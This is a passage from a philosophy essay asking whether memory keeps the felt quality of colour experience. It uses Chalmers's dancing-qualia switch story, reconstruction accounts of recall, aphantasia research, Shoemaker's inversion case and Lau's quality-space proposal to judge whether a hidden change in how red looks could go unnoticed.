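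The argument therefore depends on the assumption that people class their experiences by function. When someone looks at a red apple, light from it starts a chain of causes in her eyes and brain that ends with the word "red", and this chain must run the same way whatever the felt quality of her experience. This is a substantial assumption about experience, and nothing in the theory of memory supports it. Someone who thinks that felt qualities help to cause what people say about colours has no reason to accept it.

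Some evidence suggests that the brain classifies things without the help of experience. In *Does Perception Outstrip Our Concepts in Fineness of Grain?*, Connolly argues that the sensory system classes a thing as red before it appears red to anyone. He cites a patient who neglected the left side of her visual field after damage to the right side of her brain. She looked at drawings of two houses that were identical except that one had bright red flames on the side she neglected. She said the houses were the same, yet she reliably chose to live in the one that wasn't on fire. In a 2005 experiment, researchers used magnetic stimulation to produce something similar in people with normal sight. The subjects said they had seen nothing, but they guessed the colour of a patch correctly more often than they would have by chance.

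Connolly acknowledges that he is arguing for one interpretation of such cases. The cases suggest that some sorting by colour can happen without any felt quality. But when the woman says "red" in ordinary conditions, the apple is in plain view, and her answer could depend on a later process that does respond to how it looks. The subjects in the 2005 experiment were guessing, and although their guesses were better than chance, people name the colours they see much more easily.

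Connolly's view could count against the argument. If the apple looks red because the sensory system has classed it as red, then the same classification on Tuesday should produce the same look, and there would be no hidden change. The argument works only if classification comes before the felt quality without determining it.

A more modest version avoids the problem. Suppose the apple changes from one red to a slightly different red. The woman will call it "red" on both days, whether she classifies by function or by felt quality, because the word covers both shades. People are also likely to miss this kind of change. In their review *Categorical perception*, Goldstone and Hendrickson explain that observers tell two things apart better when the things belong to different categories, even if the physical difference is no larger. The modest version therefore has fairly good evidence behind it,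 provided that the look of an apple seen on its own can vary as finely as Raffman supposes. It does not show that red could turn to blue overnight without the woman saying so.

### When the form of the record makes no difference

A functional duplicate of the woman would report no change, regardless of what form her memory took. As in Chalmers's switch story, even a perfect picture of the earlier red would not affect the report, because functioning the same way already guarantees it.

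So explaining a duplicate's unchanged report doesn't require the claim that memory holds only descriptions. The form of the record matters only if the overnight change makes a functional difference too fine for the stored category to reflect.

| What changes overnight | Record is the word "red" | Record is a detailed image |
|---|---|---|
| Only the felt quality, with functional organization intact | No change reported | No change reported |
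| The signal for the apple's hue, within the range she calls "red" | No change reported | Change reported if it is large enough to stand out from errors of perception and memory |
| The category, so that she now calls the apple "blue" | Change reported | Change reported |

The two records lead to different reports only in the middle row. That difference comes from how precisely each record gives the hue, so a description that gave it to within a degree would serve as well as the image.

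### A slow drift, with invented figures

Changes in the middle row need not happen in a single night. Suppose that the hue the woman sees when she looks at the apple drifts by 5 degrees a day around a colour circle of 360 degrees. Suppose also that her perception of hue is subject to random error with a standard deviation of 3 degrees, and her memory of a hue to random error of 15 degrees. All these figures are invented. If the errors are independent, a simple measure of how detectable the change is divides its size by the combined error:

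detectability = change ÷ √(perceptual noise² + memory noise²)

The combined error is √(9 + 225), or about 15.3 degrees. After one day the detectability is 5 ÷ 15.3, or about 0.33. If the errors follow a bell curve, she will be right about 63 per cent of the time when asked which way the hue has moved, compared with 50 per cent by guessing. If she could see the two hues side by side, with only perceptual error on each, she would be right about 88 per cent of the time, which is the gap Raffman describes between perceiving and remembering hues.

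| Comparison | Difference in hue | Detectability | Correct about the direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hues side by side | 5 degrees | 1.18 | 88% |
| Today's hue and yesterday's record | 5 degrees | 0.33 | 63% |
| Hue after twelve days and the first day's record | 60 degrees | 3.9 | Over 99.9% |
| Hue after twelve days and a record renewed the day before | 5 degrees | 0.33 | 63% |

After twelve days, the result depends on whether the first record survives. If it does, the woman is comparing hues 60 degrees apart, with a detectability of 3.9, and can hardly miss the change. If each day's look at the apple replaces the previous day's record, she only ever compares hues 5 degrees apart, and the detectability stays near 0.33 however far the hue has drifted. If she kept a tally of her daily impressions, and her errors on different days were independent, the twelve comparisons together would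 give a detectability of about 1.1, still far below 3.9. The figure of 3.9 also assumes that an old record is as accurate as a new one. If memory noise had grown to 60 degrees by the twelfth day, the detectability would be only about 1.

A plain description can reveal this drift better than an image can. Suppose the woman remembers only that the apple looked red, and she calls a hue "orange" once it is 20 degrees from the apple's original hue. After about four days she will call the apple orange while remembering that it used to look red. The word is coarse, but it doesn't blur with time and she doesn't need to renew it. A detailed image that she renews every day would miss the drift. But the description works only if the boundary between "red" and "orange" stays fixed. If she keeps adjusting her use of "red" to fit how apples and fire engines look to her now, the boundary will drift along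 with the hue, and neither the description nor the image will reveal the change.

### A change that happens while she is looking

If the apple changes before the woman's eyes, a momentary trace of how it looked before might be enough for her to notice. In George Sperling's experiments, people saw twelve letters and numbers for 50 milliseconds. Roden reports that they said they had seen all or almost all of the characters but could identify only about four afterwards. Phillips (2015) explains that Sperling thought people briefly hold a rich but quickly fading record of the whole array, and that a cue lets them move part of it into a smaller, longer-lasting store from which they can report.

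Quilty-Dunn's *Is Iconic Memory Iconic?* argues that the short-lived store holds image-like representations. If he is right, step 2 is false for the first moments after a change. When the apple turns from red to blue, the woman would still have something like an image of the red apple to compare with the blue one. Steven Gross and Jonathan Flombaum have challenged the division into two stores, and many critics reject the further claim that people experience more of the array than they can report.

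A defender of the argument could reply that reports draw only on the durable memory store, which receives only the word "red". The person watching the apple could then miss a small shift from one shade of red to another, even as it happened. She would miss a change from red to blue only if she kept classifying the apple as "red", so the defender would again have to assume that classification follows function.

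She might also notice the change without comparing anything. Papineau thinks that people can see that two adjacent surfaces differ without first responding to each separately. If something similar is true of a patch that changes from one moment to the next, she could see the apple change without keeping any record of its earlier colour. Step 1 would then be false for changes that happen in view.

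None of this would enable the man in Chalmers's switch story to report a change in his experience, since his functional organization stays the same, but it does make his failure to report one harder to explain by the limits of memory. That explanation would require even his memory of a moment ago to leave out the felt quality of the experience, and the evidence for purely descriptive memory is weakest over so short a time.

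A change that happens in full view can also be too slow for the short-lived store to capture. If the apple's hue shifted by 5 degrees over an hour, it would shift by about a thousandth of a degree each second, far too little for the woman to see. To notice the change, she would have to remember how the apple had looked when she sat down.

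## The view that memory rebuilds the past with the present brain

When the woman with the apple thinks back to Monday, she may not only recall a fact but also picture the apple as it was, and find that it looks the same as the one in front of her. On the reconstruction view, this match is weak evidence that nothing has changed. Recalling an experience means producing a new one with the machinery the brain has now, so if that machinery changed overnight, her picture of Monday's apple changed too.

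Van Heuveln and colleagues used this idea to argue against Chalmers's switch story, in which a silicon circuit takes over the work of part of a man's brain and the apple in front of him changes from looking red to looking blue. They call the man Bob and make the circuit a copy of his visual cortex. They grant Chalmers that experiences are not themselves physical, that laws of nature link them to physical states, and even that it would be very implausible for Bob to experience dancing colours without reporting them. But they deny that anyone in the story experiences dancing colours.

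### A change of experience and an experience of change

The paper calls the system of Bob's body and brain CarboBob when his original cortex is connected and SiliBob when the silicon copy is connected. CarboBob sees red and SiliBob sees blue, so the flip brings a change of experience, meaning that the experience after it differs from the one before. To have an experience of change, Bob would also have to experience the shift from red to blue. A man whose hearing dulls over twenty years undergoes a large change of experience, but he may never experience the change.

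Van Heuveln and colleagues argue that Chalmers moves from a change of experience to an experience of change without giving a reason. They blame his descriptions of colours changing "before my eyes" and, in another paper, dancing before the system's "inner eye". These descriptions suggest a viewer in the unreplaced part of the brain who inspects whatever colours the connected cortex delivers. There is no such viewer, because the rest of Bob's brain can't see as Bob does without a visual cortex. Chalmers needs the newly connected system to experience a change when the switch flips, and Van Heuveln and colleagues offer three arguments that it doesn't.

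### Recollection after the switch

They begin by assuming that a system can experience a change in what it sees only by recalling what it saw before. *Synaptic clock as a neural substrate of consciousness* (2020) goes further and holds that nobody can even conceive of an experienced change without remembering an earlier state. Changes that happen in full view may be an exception, if people can see directly that a patch differs from how it was a moment ago.

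One way to recollect a colour would be to consult a "visual qualia databank", a store of the qualities of past experiences. SiliBob could retrieve CarboBob's red from it, compare it with his own blue and see that they differ. Van Heuveln and colleagues think the switch story often seems to rely on such a databank. They reject the databank because, on Chalmers's own dualism, experiences are not physical states, so a brain can't store them.

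That is too quick, because a brain might store a physical trace, and the laws of nature might link the revival of that trace to an experience of red. A databank still would not help SiliBob, because the neural and silicon circuits send exactly the same signals to the rest of the brain. A store located there would receive the same trace whether Bob was seeing red or blue.

On their alternative, recollection reactivates some of the mechanisms that were at work in the original experience, and this new activity has an experience of its own. Suppose CarboBob was looking at the apple when the switch flipped:

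1. SiliBob's memory has the same functional organization as CarboBob's. He therefore remembers looking at an apple, even though the silicon cortex was disconnected at the time.
2. The mechanisms that give rise to colour experience are in the visual cortex. If they weren't, replacing the cortex could not have turned red to blue.
3. To recollect the apple's colour, SiliBob uses those same mechanisms, which are now silicon.
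4. He therefore sees the apple as blue and also remembers it as blue.

To SiliBob, the apple never changed colour, so we should expect him to report no change. If the switch flips back, CarboBob will see red and remember red. Both say "red" throughout because their words depend on their functional organization.

The argument depends mostly on the third step, because the second shows only that the cortex produces the colours Bob sees, not those he recalls. For the claim about recall, the 1998 paper relies on a one-line note that psychological evidence supports the view, but it cites no such evidence.

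### A false memory in place of a bare fact

On both the propositional and the reconstructive view, the woman will say on Tuesday that nothing has changed, but for different reasons. If she remembers only the fact that the apple looked red, she can't compare how it looked then with how it looks now. If she reconstructs the experience, she has a vivid recollection that matches what she sees now, but its felt quality is wrong. This false memory would probably make her more confident that nothing has changed.

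The two views are compatible, because the brain could store propositions and use them to reconstruct the experience at recall. Pylyshyn argued that picturing the apple doesn't reveal the form of the stored record, so that record could be a description. The brain could keep only the words "red apple, kitchen, morning" overnight, and the visual cortex as it is on Tuesday could supply the apple's appearance.

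They make different predictions about some changes, depending on where in the visual system the change occurs. Suppose the lens of the woman's eye became slightly tinted overnight, shifting the apple's hue within the range she calls red. Her cortex would be unchanged, so a detailed reconstruction would look the way the apple did on Monday, and she might notice the difference. She would not notice it if her record held only the word "red". If her cortex changed instead, so that the same signals from the eye produced a slightly different look, the reconstruction would change in the same way as the apple's look, and she would notice nothing, however detailed her record was.

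If recall shares only some of its machinery with perception, a change in experience is harder to detect but can still be noticed. In the invented example of the drifting hue, a record that survived twelve days made a shift of 60 degrees almost impossible to miss. If her recollection had also shifted by 60 degrees, she would have no difference to detect. If it had shifted by only 48, a difference of 12 degrees would remain, and with the same errors as before, she would be right about its direction about 78 per cent of the time.

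### The whole brain and the present physical state

In a second version, the switch replaces Bob's entire brain. Each flip instantly makes a copy in the other material and destroys the original. Van Heuveln and colleagues point out that the silicon brain might as well have existed without a carbon brain before it. SiliBob doesn't exclaim that he has just become conscious, and what CarboBob was seeing makes no difference to what SiliBob experiences now. They hold that replacing only the visual cortex must have the same result, since the cortex determines the colours in both versions.

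Chalmers can accept everything in the whole-brain version and still deny that it carries over to a small replacement, because his limit of a tenth of the brain is meant to keep the same person present throughout.

The final argument does not refer to persons. Any experience of change that SiliBob has must correspond to one of his physical states. Just after the flip, his physical state is exactly what it would have been if the silicon cortex had been connected all along. If it had been connected all along, he would notice no change, so he notices none after the flip either.

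This is the most careful of the three arguments, but it assumes that SiliBob's experience depends only on his state at an instant. If it takes a fifth of a second to experience a change, the activity responsible could begin in neurons and end in silicon, which never happens in a system that was silicon all along. In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, Chalmers concedes that his argument can't rule out felt qualities that depend on the past. His example is a person who sees green where a physical twin sees red because they were born in different hemispheres. He finds that implausible, but dependence on the last fifth of a second is much less strange.

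The final argument also depends on the recollection argument more than it seems to. Suppose SiliBob's silicon cortex had always been connected, but his recollections came from neural tissue elsewhere in his brain. The flip would make no difference to him, yet he would see apples as blue and remember them as red every day of his life.

### One subject or two

At one point van Heuveln and colleagues suggest that flipping the switch might alternate between two individuals, each with a separate phenomenal world. They advise against arguing about this, because one can reasonably identify individuals by either their physical make-up or their functional organization, and that choice determines whether there are two.

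In a set of replies to critics that he stopped updating around 2005, Chalmers nevertheless treats the number of subjects as the main issue. He agrees that his argument fails if there are two. But he thinks replacing a small part of the visual cortex seems unlikely to change who Bob is, and if a tenth of the brain is too much, he will accept 5 per cent or less. William Greenberg had similarly objected that a person's sense of being the same person is not enough. Chalmers agrees, since that sense would survive even a 75 per cent replacement, but says that a small replacement preserves identity itself. In response to the charge of equivocation, he says he requires only that the changing experiences belong to one individual, not that the individual notice the change, which the set-up makes impossible.

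This answers the suggestion of two subjects well, but leaves out recollection. Suppose there is only one Bob, and the colour he remembers changes from red to blue along with the colour he sees. His experience has then changed without his being able to notice. Chalmers finds this incredible because he thinks a rational, attentive person could notice such a change, but the reconstruction view explains why Bob could not. The recollection argument therefore works whether there is one subject or two. If there are two, SiliBob's memory is wrong about who saw the apple as well as about how it looked.

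*The Causal Topography of Cognition* (2012) criticises Chalmers but allows that Bob might feel the difference. It compares feeling to motion. A computer model of the planets can share their causal structure although nothing in it moves. If causal structure is likewise not enough for feeling, switching between two circuits with the same organization could change what Bob feels without changing his behaviour, and only he could detect the change. The paper argues that Chalmers simply assumes there could be no such change. But if Bob's judgements are part of his functional organization, it is unclear how he could detect it. The reconstruction view avoids this difficulty because Bob would have no difference to detect.

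### If recall uses tissue that the switch leaves alone

Chalmers's series of systems runs from an all-neural brain to an all-silicon one. On the reconstruction view, the subject at the start sees and remembers the apple as red, and the subject at the end sees and remembers it as blue. If seeing and recalling use the same machinery, the seen and remembered colours change together. Otherwise, some system in the middle may see the apple in one colour and remember it in the other.

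| Source of the recalled look | What SiliBob sees | What he recalls | What he reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, because he keeps only the fact | Blue | That the apple looked red | No change |
| The silicon cortex | Blue | An apple with a blue look | No change |
| Neural tissue outside the cortex that the switch replaces | Blue | An apple with a red look | No change |

The last row is a serious problem for anyone who uses reconstruction to answer Chalmers. A recollection is a present experience, so this SiliBob has a blue experience and a red one at the same time and judges them to be alike. Poor memory can't explain that mistake. It resembles Joe's mistake about two uniforms that look the same to him, and Chalmers can say that a rational man would not make it. Reconstruction avoids this result only if recall and perception share their machinery for colour so closely that no step in the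 series separates them.

### Evidence that recall reuses sensory areas

*Human fMRI Reveals That Delayed Action Re-Recruits Visual Perception* traces the proposal that remembering re-excites the part of the brain that sensation first excited to Karl Wernicke and William James. Recordings from single neurons now support it. Wadia and colleagues showed people hundreds of images while recording from the ventral temporal cortex, a region involved in recognizing objects. According to *A shared code for perceiving and imagining objects*, about 80 per cent of the visually responsive neurons represented objects with a code distributed across many cells. The participants then closed their eyes and imagined an object they had seen. Michigan Public's *In the brain, objects seen and imagined follow the same neural path* (2026) reports that about 40 per cent of the neurons that had responded to the object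 became active again, roughly as strongly as before. Fleming and Dijkstra (2026), in *A neuronal basis for mental imagery*, describe this as rare single-neuron evidence that imagery reactivates a perceptual code. Still, most of the neurons did not reactivate, and the study concerned objects rather than the look of a colour.

The evidence about colour is thinner. *A meta-analytic review of multisensory imagery* pooled seven experiments on imagined colour, with 76 participants in all. The largest cluster of activity overlapped V4, an area important for colour vision, but by only 42 cubic millimetres, the volume of a cube about 3.5 millimetres wide. *Neuroradiological Insights into Visual Mental Imagery* adds that activity patterns in V4 can predict how well people perform on colour imagery tasks. *Cortical depth profiles in primary visual cortex for illusory and imaginary experiences* used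 activity in the primary visual cortex to identify which colour 16 people were imagining, with about 60 per cent accuracy. This worked only at the deepest level of the cortex, where the researchers expected feedback from higher areas rather than signals from the eye. So recall may use the same area as perception but activate it differently.

Recall also engages areas that a copy of the visual cortex would leave out. Bone, Ahmad and Buchsbaum (2020), in *Feature-specific neural reactivation during episodic memory*, asked people to recall images. Activity related to edges, facial features and meanings such as "terrier" returned throughout the visual pathways and into the frontal cortex. Memories were more vivid when the activity for edges and facial features returned more strongly. *Modality-agnostic decoding of vision and language from fMRI* describes a dispute over whether imagery depends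 on early visual areas or on higher visual areas and networks in the frontal and parietal lobes. Early areas may be involved only when a task requires fine detail. *Perception and memory have distinct spatial tuning properties in human visual cortex* finds that even areas used in both perception and recall respond to location differently in recall.

It is harder to say which of this activity gives a recollection its felt quality. In *Working memory signals in early visual cortex*, people with strong and weak imagery remembered images over short delays. Researchers could reconstruct the images from activity in early visual cortex equally well in both groups, so these signals can apparently occur with little or no felt imagery. Bowen and Kark (2016), in *Episodic Memory Retrieval Functionally Relies on Very Rapid Reactivation*, also note that fMRI is too slow to separate the reactivation of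 a trace from the retrieval thought to follow it. Some of the activity in visual areas could therefore result from remembering rather than cause it.

The evidence makes it plausible that SiliBob would use his silicon cortex to recall at least part of how the apple looked. But the reply to Chalmers works only if seeing and recalling colour use almost entirely the same parts of the brain, and nobody has shown that they do.

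### Whether hidden drift becomes harder to dismiss

Chalmers warned that without the noticing principle, people couldn't dismiss the idea that red turns to blue and back as the molecules in their neurons change. On the reconstruction view, they couldn't dismiss it by remembering how red used to look, because the remembered red would change along with the seen one. One would expect a lifetime of vivid, consistent recollections whether or not red had stayed the same. Propositional memory is less misleading, since a person who found that she could recall only the fact and not the experience might at least suspend judgement.

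However, the view doesn't make such a drift more likely. Someone who thinks that felt qualities depend on the brain's material could say that they depend on its cells being neurons, and the cells remain neurons as their molecules are replaced. Chalmers sees no principled reason why replacing neurons with silicon should matter if changes within neurons do not. There is such a reason on the kind of biological theory that Mogensen discusses, because it identifies an experience with a pattern of activity in a brain.

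Noa Latham thought people could be certain that their experience had not changed radically in the very recent past. Chalmers replied that they can be no more certain of this than that the world wasn't created in the very recent past. Neither possibility can be ruled out for certain, but recent creation is more far-fetched, because the world would have to begin with billions of people who already had detailed false memories. If felt qualities depend on something that changes while function stays the same, and recall uses the same machinery as sight, then the drift that changes how red looks will also falsify the memory of how it used to look.

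## The view that memory keeps something sensory

The woman with the apple could detect an overnight change if she kept a trace of how the apple looked on Monday and could compare it with how the apple looked on Tuesday. The trace would have to hold more than the fact that the apple looked red, and recalling it would have to bring back Monday's look even if the way she sees red had since changed. There is fairly good evidence that people keep more than facts, but much less evidence that what they keep would be unaffected by the change.

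### Pictures and descriptions

The psychologist Stephen Kosslyn held that mental images are picture-like representations. Each part of such a representation stands for a part of the object, and parts that are close together on the object are close together in the representation. In a description, by contrast, the words for an apple's stem and base can come anywhere in the sentence. Kosslyn's main opponent was Pylyshyn, who thought the mind works with symbolic descriptions even when people seem to be looking at an inner picture.

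Much of their debate concerned experiments on timing. *Aphantasia reimagined* (Phillips, 2025) describes a classic one from 1971, in which Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler showed people pairs of three-dimensional shapes and asked whether one was a rotated version of the other. The time people took to answer rose in a straight line with the angle between the two shapes. People said they turned one shape in their minds until it lined up with the other. If they were turning something picture-like, it would have to pass through the angles in between, which would explain the steady rise. It is less obvious why a list of facts about the shape should take longer to check at 120 degrees than at 60.

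Pylyshyn replied that such results reflect what people know about seeing, not the format of their images. Someone who imagines an object turning tries to reproduce what she would see if it really turned, and she knows that a large turn takes longer than a small one. She could do this with descriptions. This reply works best for experiments that tell people to imagine a movement. Shepard and Metzler only asked people to judge whether the shapes matched, so Pylyshyn also has to explain why people would imitate a slow turn without being asked to. Perhaps a system of descriptions can only update a shape's orientation in small steps, but then the descriptions would behave rather like Kosslyn's pictures.

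Even if Kosslyn was right about rotation, the result is little evidence about how we remember red, because it concerns shape and position, which a black-and-white picture would show just as well. Colour may even make rotation harder. Phillips cites a 2008 experiment in which inconsistent colours on the shapes made people with low spatial ability perform worse, apparently because they were imagining the shapes in colour. He also notes that people rotate shapes in depth as easily as flat on the page, which suggests that they use schematic representations with little visual detail.

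Brain imaging later seemed to support Kosslyn, because the primary visual cortex is active during imagery tasks. But *Quantifying Aphantasia through drawing* (Bainbridge, Pounder and colleagues, 2020) reports that other researchers came to think that imagery has both picture-like and propositional elements. If so, the woman could remember the apple's position on the table in a picture-like form and its colour only as a fact.

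### People who remember without images

Between 1 and 4 per cent of people have aphantasia, meaning they can form few or no mental images at will. Researchers usually identify them with a questionnaire that asks people to picture sixteen things, such as details of a rising sun, and to rate how vivid each image is. The lowest rating reads "No image at all, you only 'know' that you are thinking of the object". This is close to a definition of propositional memory, so people who choose it for every item might show what it is like to have such a memory.

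Bainbridge and colleagues tested 61 people with aphantasia and 52 with typical imagery. Participants studied photographs of a kitchen, a bedroom and a living room for ten seconds each, without knowing what would come next. They then drew the rooms from memory with a computer mouse, and later copied the photographs while looking at them. Online scorers who didn't know the purpose of the study judged which objects each drawing contained.

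| | Aphantasia | Typical imagery |
|---|---|---|
| Objects per drawing from memory | 4.98 | 6.32 |
| Objects per copy | 20.07 | 18.00 |
| Memory drawings with any colour | 21.6% | 38.2% |
| Copies with any colour | 39.4% | 46.2% |
| Memory drawings with written labels | 29.6% | 16.0% |
| Memory drawings with an object that wasn't in the photograph | 3 of 176 | 14 of 152 |

The two groups did not differ significantly when they copied, so poor drawing or lack of effort can't easily explain the differences in their drawings from memory. Participants with aphantasia left out objects and colour and wrote more words. One reported having "had to remember a list of objects rather than the picture". Yet they placed and sized the objects they did remember as accurately as everyone else.

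Phillips objects that the drawings may reflect caution instead of poor memory. People with aphantasia rarely drew objects that weren't there, as one would expect if they left out anything they weren't sure of. Someone who half remembers a red rug might leave it black for the same reason. His objection weakens the case that they had lost the colours, but other evidence for a real loss of imagery doesn't depend on what people choose to draw. When an experimenter shows a red pattern to one eye and a green pattern to the other, people see the two patterns in turn. Most people are more likely to see the red pattern first if they have just imagined it, but people with aphantasia are not. Their pupils also don't shrink when they try to imagine something bright.

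Phillips thinks that people with aphantasia typically lack images of how objects look, including their colours, but have spatial imagery, which represents where things are and how they are arranged. Brain damage can impair one kind of imagery and leave the other largely intact. In 1985 researchers described one patient who had excellent spatial imagery but struggled to imagine colours, faces and animals, and another with roughly the opposite problem. Spatial imagery would explain why the drawings were so accurate in layout, and why Pounder, Jacob and colleagues, in *Only minimal differences between individuals with congenital aphantasia and those with typical imagery*, found that twenty people with aphantasia did about as well as others on mental rotation.

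If Phillips is right, people with aphantasia don't have purely propositional memories, though their memory for colour might still come close. But in other experiments they seem to retain visual detail that a hasty description would miss. In a 2022 experiment, people saw a striped patch at a random angle for a quarter of a second, followed by a masking pattern that left little time to put the angle into words. Nine seconds later, those with aphantasia reported the angle as well as everyone else did. In an earlier study that showed the patches for a second or more, people with aphantasia seemed to rely on labels such as "two o'clock". They may be able to use either visual detail or verbal labels, depending on the task.

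People can answer some questions about colour without an image. Schwarzkopf, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Vividness of mental imagery reflects a broad range of internally generated visual experiences*, asked 95 people whether a Christmas tree or a frozen pea is the darker green. All but two chose the tree. About 70 per cent said they had pictured the two and compared them, while a quarter said they simply knew. Of the 18 people who said their thought of an apple was more like a list of adjectives than a picture, 11 said they simply knew. A propositional memory can therefore hold finer facts about colour than the word "green", if the person has learned them. The woman is unlikely to have learned on Monday how her apple's red would compare with a red she hadn't yet seen.

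The same survey raises a doubt about the questionnaire. Many people who rate their images as vivid also say that they don't literally see anything when they close their eyes and imagine an apple. Schwarzkopf and colleagues suggest that someone like this might give the lowest rating, that she "only knows", because she takes the question to be about seeing, even though she could still have a picture in mind. Some people who appear to remember only facts may just use the word "see" more strictly than others.

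The clearest losses in aphantasia concern people's own pasts. According to *Missing images*, people with aphantasia recall fewer details of recent and distant events, including the time, the place, what they felt and what they saw. Their memories also tend to be less emotional, and they have less confidence in what they remember. One participant quoted in *The role of subjective interoception in autobiographical deficits in aphantasia* had almost no memory of their wedding or the births of their children. That is a far greater loss than a missing shade of red. Someone whose memory was propositional only in the sense that matters for the apple could still recall her wedding in great detail, except for how its colours looked.

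Some people with aphantasia show smaller losses, in speed or precision. *Dissociating voluntary mental imagery and mental simulation* describes an experiment in which people with aphantasia judged imagined objects as accurately as others did, but more slowly, except when the judgement was about space. It also describes one person with aphantasia who matched other people on a memory task until the task required high precision. We would expect this result if the person had only a coarse description to work with, though a single case is weak evidence.

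A person who can't summon an image may still have kept a sensory trace. Phillips suggests that people with aphantasia may have normal memory traces that they can't turn into images, but that become active when they see the thing again. In the drawing study, both groups recognised the photographs almost perfectly. The test was easy because they only had to tell each photograph apart from one of a different room, and it didn't test memory for shades. But if Phillips's suggestion holds for colour, a woman with aphantasia might sense a change in the apple, much as Pruss can recognise a pain even though he no longer remembers how it felt.

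### Shoemaker's man who notices

Wittgenstein imagined a speaker who wakes to find everything red looking blue and vice versa, and who says so at once. In 1982, Sydney Shoemaker built on this kind of case with a person who notices that his colour experience has inverted. If such a person is possible, it may seem that memory must keep the look of things, because he compares how tomatoes look now with how they looked yesterday.

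On the first morning, however, he needs only remembered facts, as Perry did with his cards. He wants to call the tomato "green" but remembers that tomatoes looked red. Weeks later, when he has relearned his colour words and calls tomatoes "red" again, he can still report the change because he remembers that he announced it. He can even say that tomatoes now look the way grass used to, if that is how he put it to himself at the time.

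Only a man who never went through a period of confusion would need a sensory record to notice the change. If his use of colour words changed overnight along with his colours, he would wake up already calling the new look of tomatoes "red", and he would be in the same position as the woman with the apple. A reader of Shoemaker who thinks this man would notice too is already assuming that he remembers what red used to be like. The original case can't support that assumption, because remembered descriptions would be enough for the man in that case to notice.

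The case also assumes that the inversion does not affect recall. If the man recalls yesterday's tomato using the same processes he now uses to see, the remembered tomato will also have the new look. He would then want to call tomatoes "green" while seeming to remember that they had always looked this way. He would know that something was wrong, but he might suspect a problem with his color words before he suspected one with his vision.

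### Red as a remembered place among the colours

So far the question has been whether memory stores the felt quality of red after the experience is over. The neuroscientist Hakwan Lau and his co-authors Matthias Michel, Joseph LeDoux and Stephen Fleming propose that an experience has its felt quality in the first place because of what the brain remembers about how that experience relates to others.

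They begin with the idea that one can specify what seeing red is like by saying exactly how similar it is to every other possible experience. Seeing red is a little like seeing orange or purple, less like seeing blue, and nothing like seeing black. They measure similarity by how hard it is to tell two things apart. Scarlet is close to crimson because people confuse the two more easily than they confuse either with blue. They then map experiences as points, placed farther apart the easier they are to distinguish, and call this map a mental quality space.

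The visual cortex already has something like this layout, since similar colours activate overlapping groups of neurons. Lau and his co-authors doubt that this is enough, because it doesn't explain how a person knows without effort what her experience is like. They suggest that areas towards the front of the brain learn the layout over time and hold it as an implicit memory, much as someone keeps a skill that she can't put into words. When she sees the apple, these areas automatically register where the experience lies in the layout. Lau and his co-authors regard much of this as speculative. The best evidence they cite for such a layout in the frontal cortex comes from people trained to imagine moving between mixtures of two smells, and it is unclear whether the brain uses one outside the laboratory.

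If the proposal is right, a change in the look of red is a change in remembered relations, so it must show up in which things the woman finds similar. Suppose, with invented figures, that on Monday the apple is 2 units from a tomato and 6 from a plum. If the apple alone moves overnight to a point 4 units from each, on Tuesday she will judge it equally like both. An experimenter who recorded her judgements on both days would see the difference.

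The woman herself might not notice the change. On Tuesday she has only Tuesday's map, and the proposal doesn't require her brain to keep Monday's. Lau and his co-authors think the brain may need to keep learning to maintain the map, which suggests that new versions replace old ones. Her brain and her judgements would differ from before, but that difference wouldn't preserve how red used to look. To notice the change, she would need a separate record, for example that on Monday the apple had struck her as much more like a tomato than a plum.

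Their account of recalling particular events makes her position harder still. They allow that it might be efficient for the brain to store events compactly, without the fine detail of the map. On their view, when people consciously recollect an event, they project the details back into the space of sensory qualities, which helps them compare it with other experiences. If the woman projects Monday's apple onto Tuesday's map, the apple she recalls has Tuesday's look. A theory that makes memory essential to felt quality is thus quite compatible with the reconstruction view.

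Some changes would leave no trace, because they would keep every distance on the map the same. Lau's proposal implies that these are not changes in felt quality. Someone who believes in perfectly hidden inversions will see this as a reason to reject the proposal.

### Remembering the experience, or how the apple appeared

An argument from the sixth-century Buddhist philosopher Dignāga offers a different kind of support for subjective memory. He argued that because people remember their experiences, they must have been aware of them at the time. Uriah Kriegel and Anna Giustina have recently revived the argument. In their version, a person can remember an event only if she was aware of it when it happened, and she could in principle remember any conscious experience. She must therefore be aware of every conscious experience while she has it.

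The second premise is the one that matters for the apple, because if the woman can remember her experience of Monday's apple, and not only the apple, then perhaps she can compare that experience with Tuesday's. Giustina defends the premise with the example of a car accident. A witness can recall not only the car and the bang but also how the car looked to her and how the bang sounded. Suppose that an illusion made her see a red car as green, and that years later she seems to remember a red one. She has surely misremembered, even though the car was red. The accuracy of her memory must therefore depend on her experience and not just on the car.

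Amit Chaturvedi answers this in *Recall the memory argument for inner awareness*. He relies on the claim that perceptual experience is transparent, and he distinguishes two versions of it. The first says that the things people are aware of in experience are really in the world. Giustina's illusion counts against this version, since nothing at the scene was green. The second says only that everything in an experience appears to belong to the world, whether or not it does. This version allows for the illusion, in which the green seemed to be on the car. The witness who now remembers a red car is wrong about how the world appeared to her, and Chaturvedi thinks this explains her mistake without appealing to any memory of the experience itself.

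Feelings seem to pose a problem for Chaturvedi, because a person who remembers being nervous before an interview seems to remember something about herself rather than the room. He replies that nervousness and pain can present the state of one's body, much as sight presents the state of the street. Moods such as elation may not be about anything, but even if people remember moods as experiences, it wouldn't follow that they remember seeing red in the same way.

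Kriegel proposes another candidate, the sense that each experience is *for me*. Chaturvedi uses an argument from the tenth-century philosopher Utpaladeva to reply that memory can't retrieve this. A recollection is itself an experience, so it has the same sense of being for me, and the person has no way to tell the remembered sense from the present one. She can't appeal to the remembered one's feeling past, because it didn't feel past when it happened, so a memory that presents it as past isn't accurate in the strict sense that the argument requires.

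Chaturvedi's answer is less of a problem for the example of the woman with the apple than it may seem. She only needs to recall how the apple appeared on Monday, not her experience as something separate from the apple, and he allows that people can remember how the world appeared. If what it is like to see the apple is just how the apple appears, a change in the felt quality of red would also be a change in the apple's apparent colour. But "how it appeared" could mean the exact look or only that it appeared red, and his argument doesn't settle how much of the appearance her memory retains.

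Kriegel and Giustina's revival of Dignāga's argument doesn't settle whether memory keeps felt qualities either. They claim only that it is conceivable for someone to remember any given experience, and they count a recollection as a memory only if it is accurate. Their premise could be true even if human memory kept no felt qualities. If the woman's picture of Monday's apple has the wrong red, they will say that she isn't remembering that red, but she can't discover this by examining the picture.

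### Fine detail and felt quality

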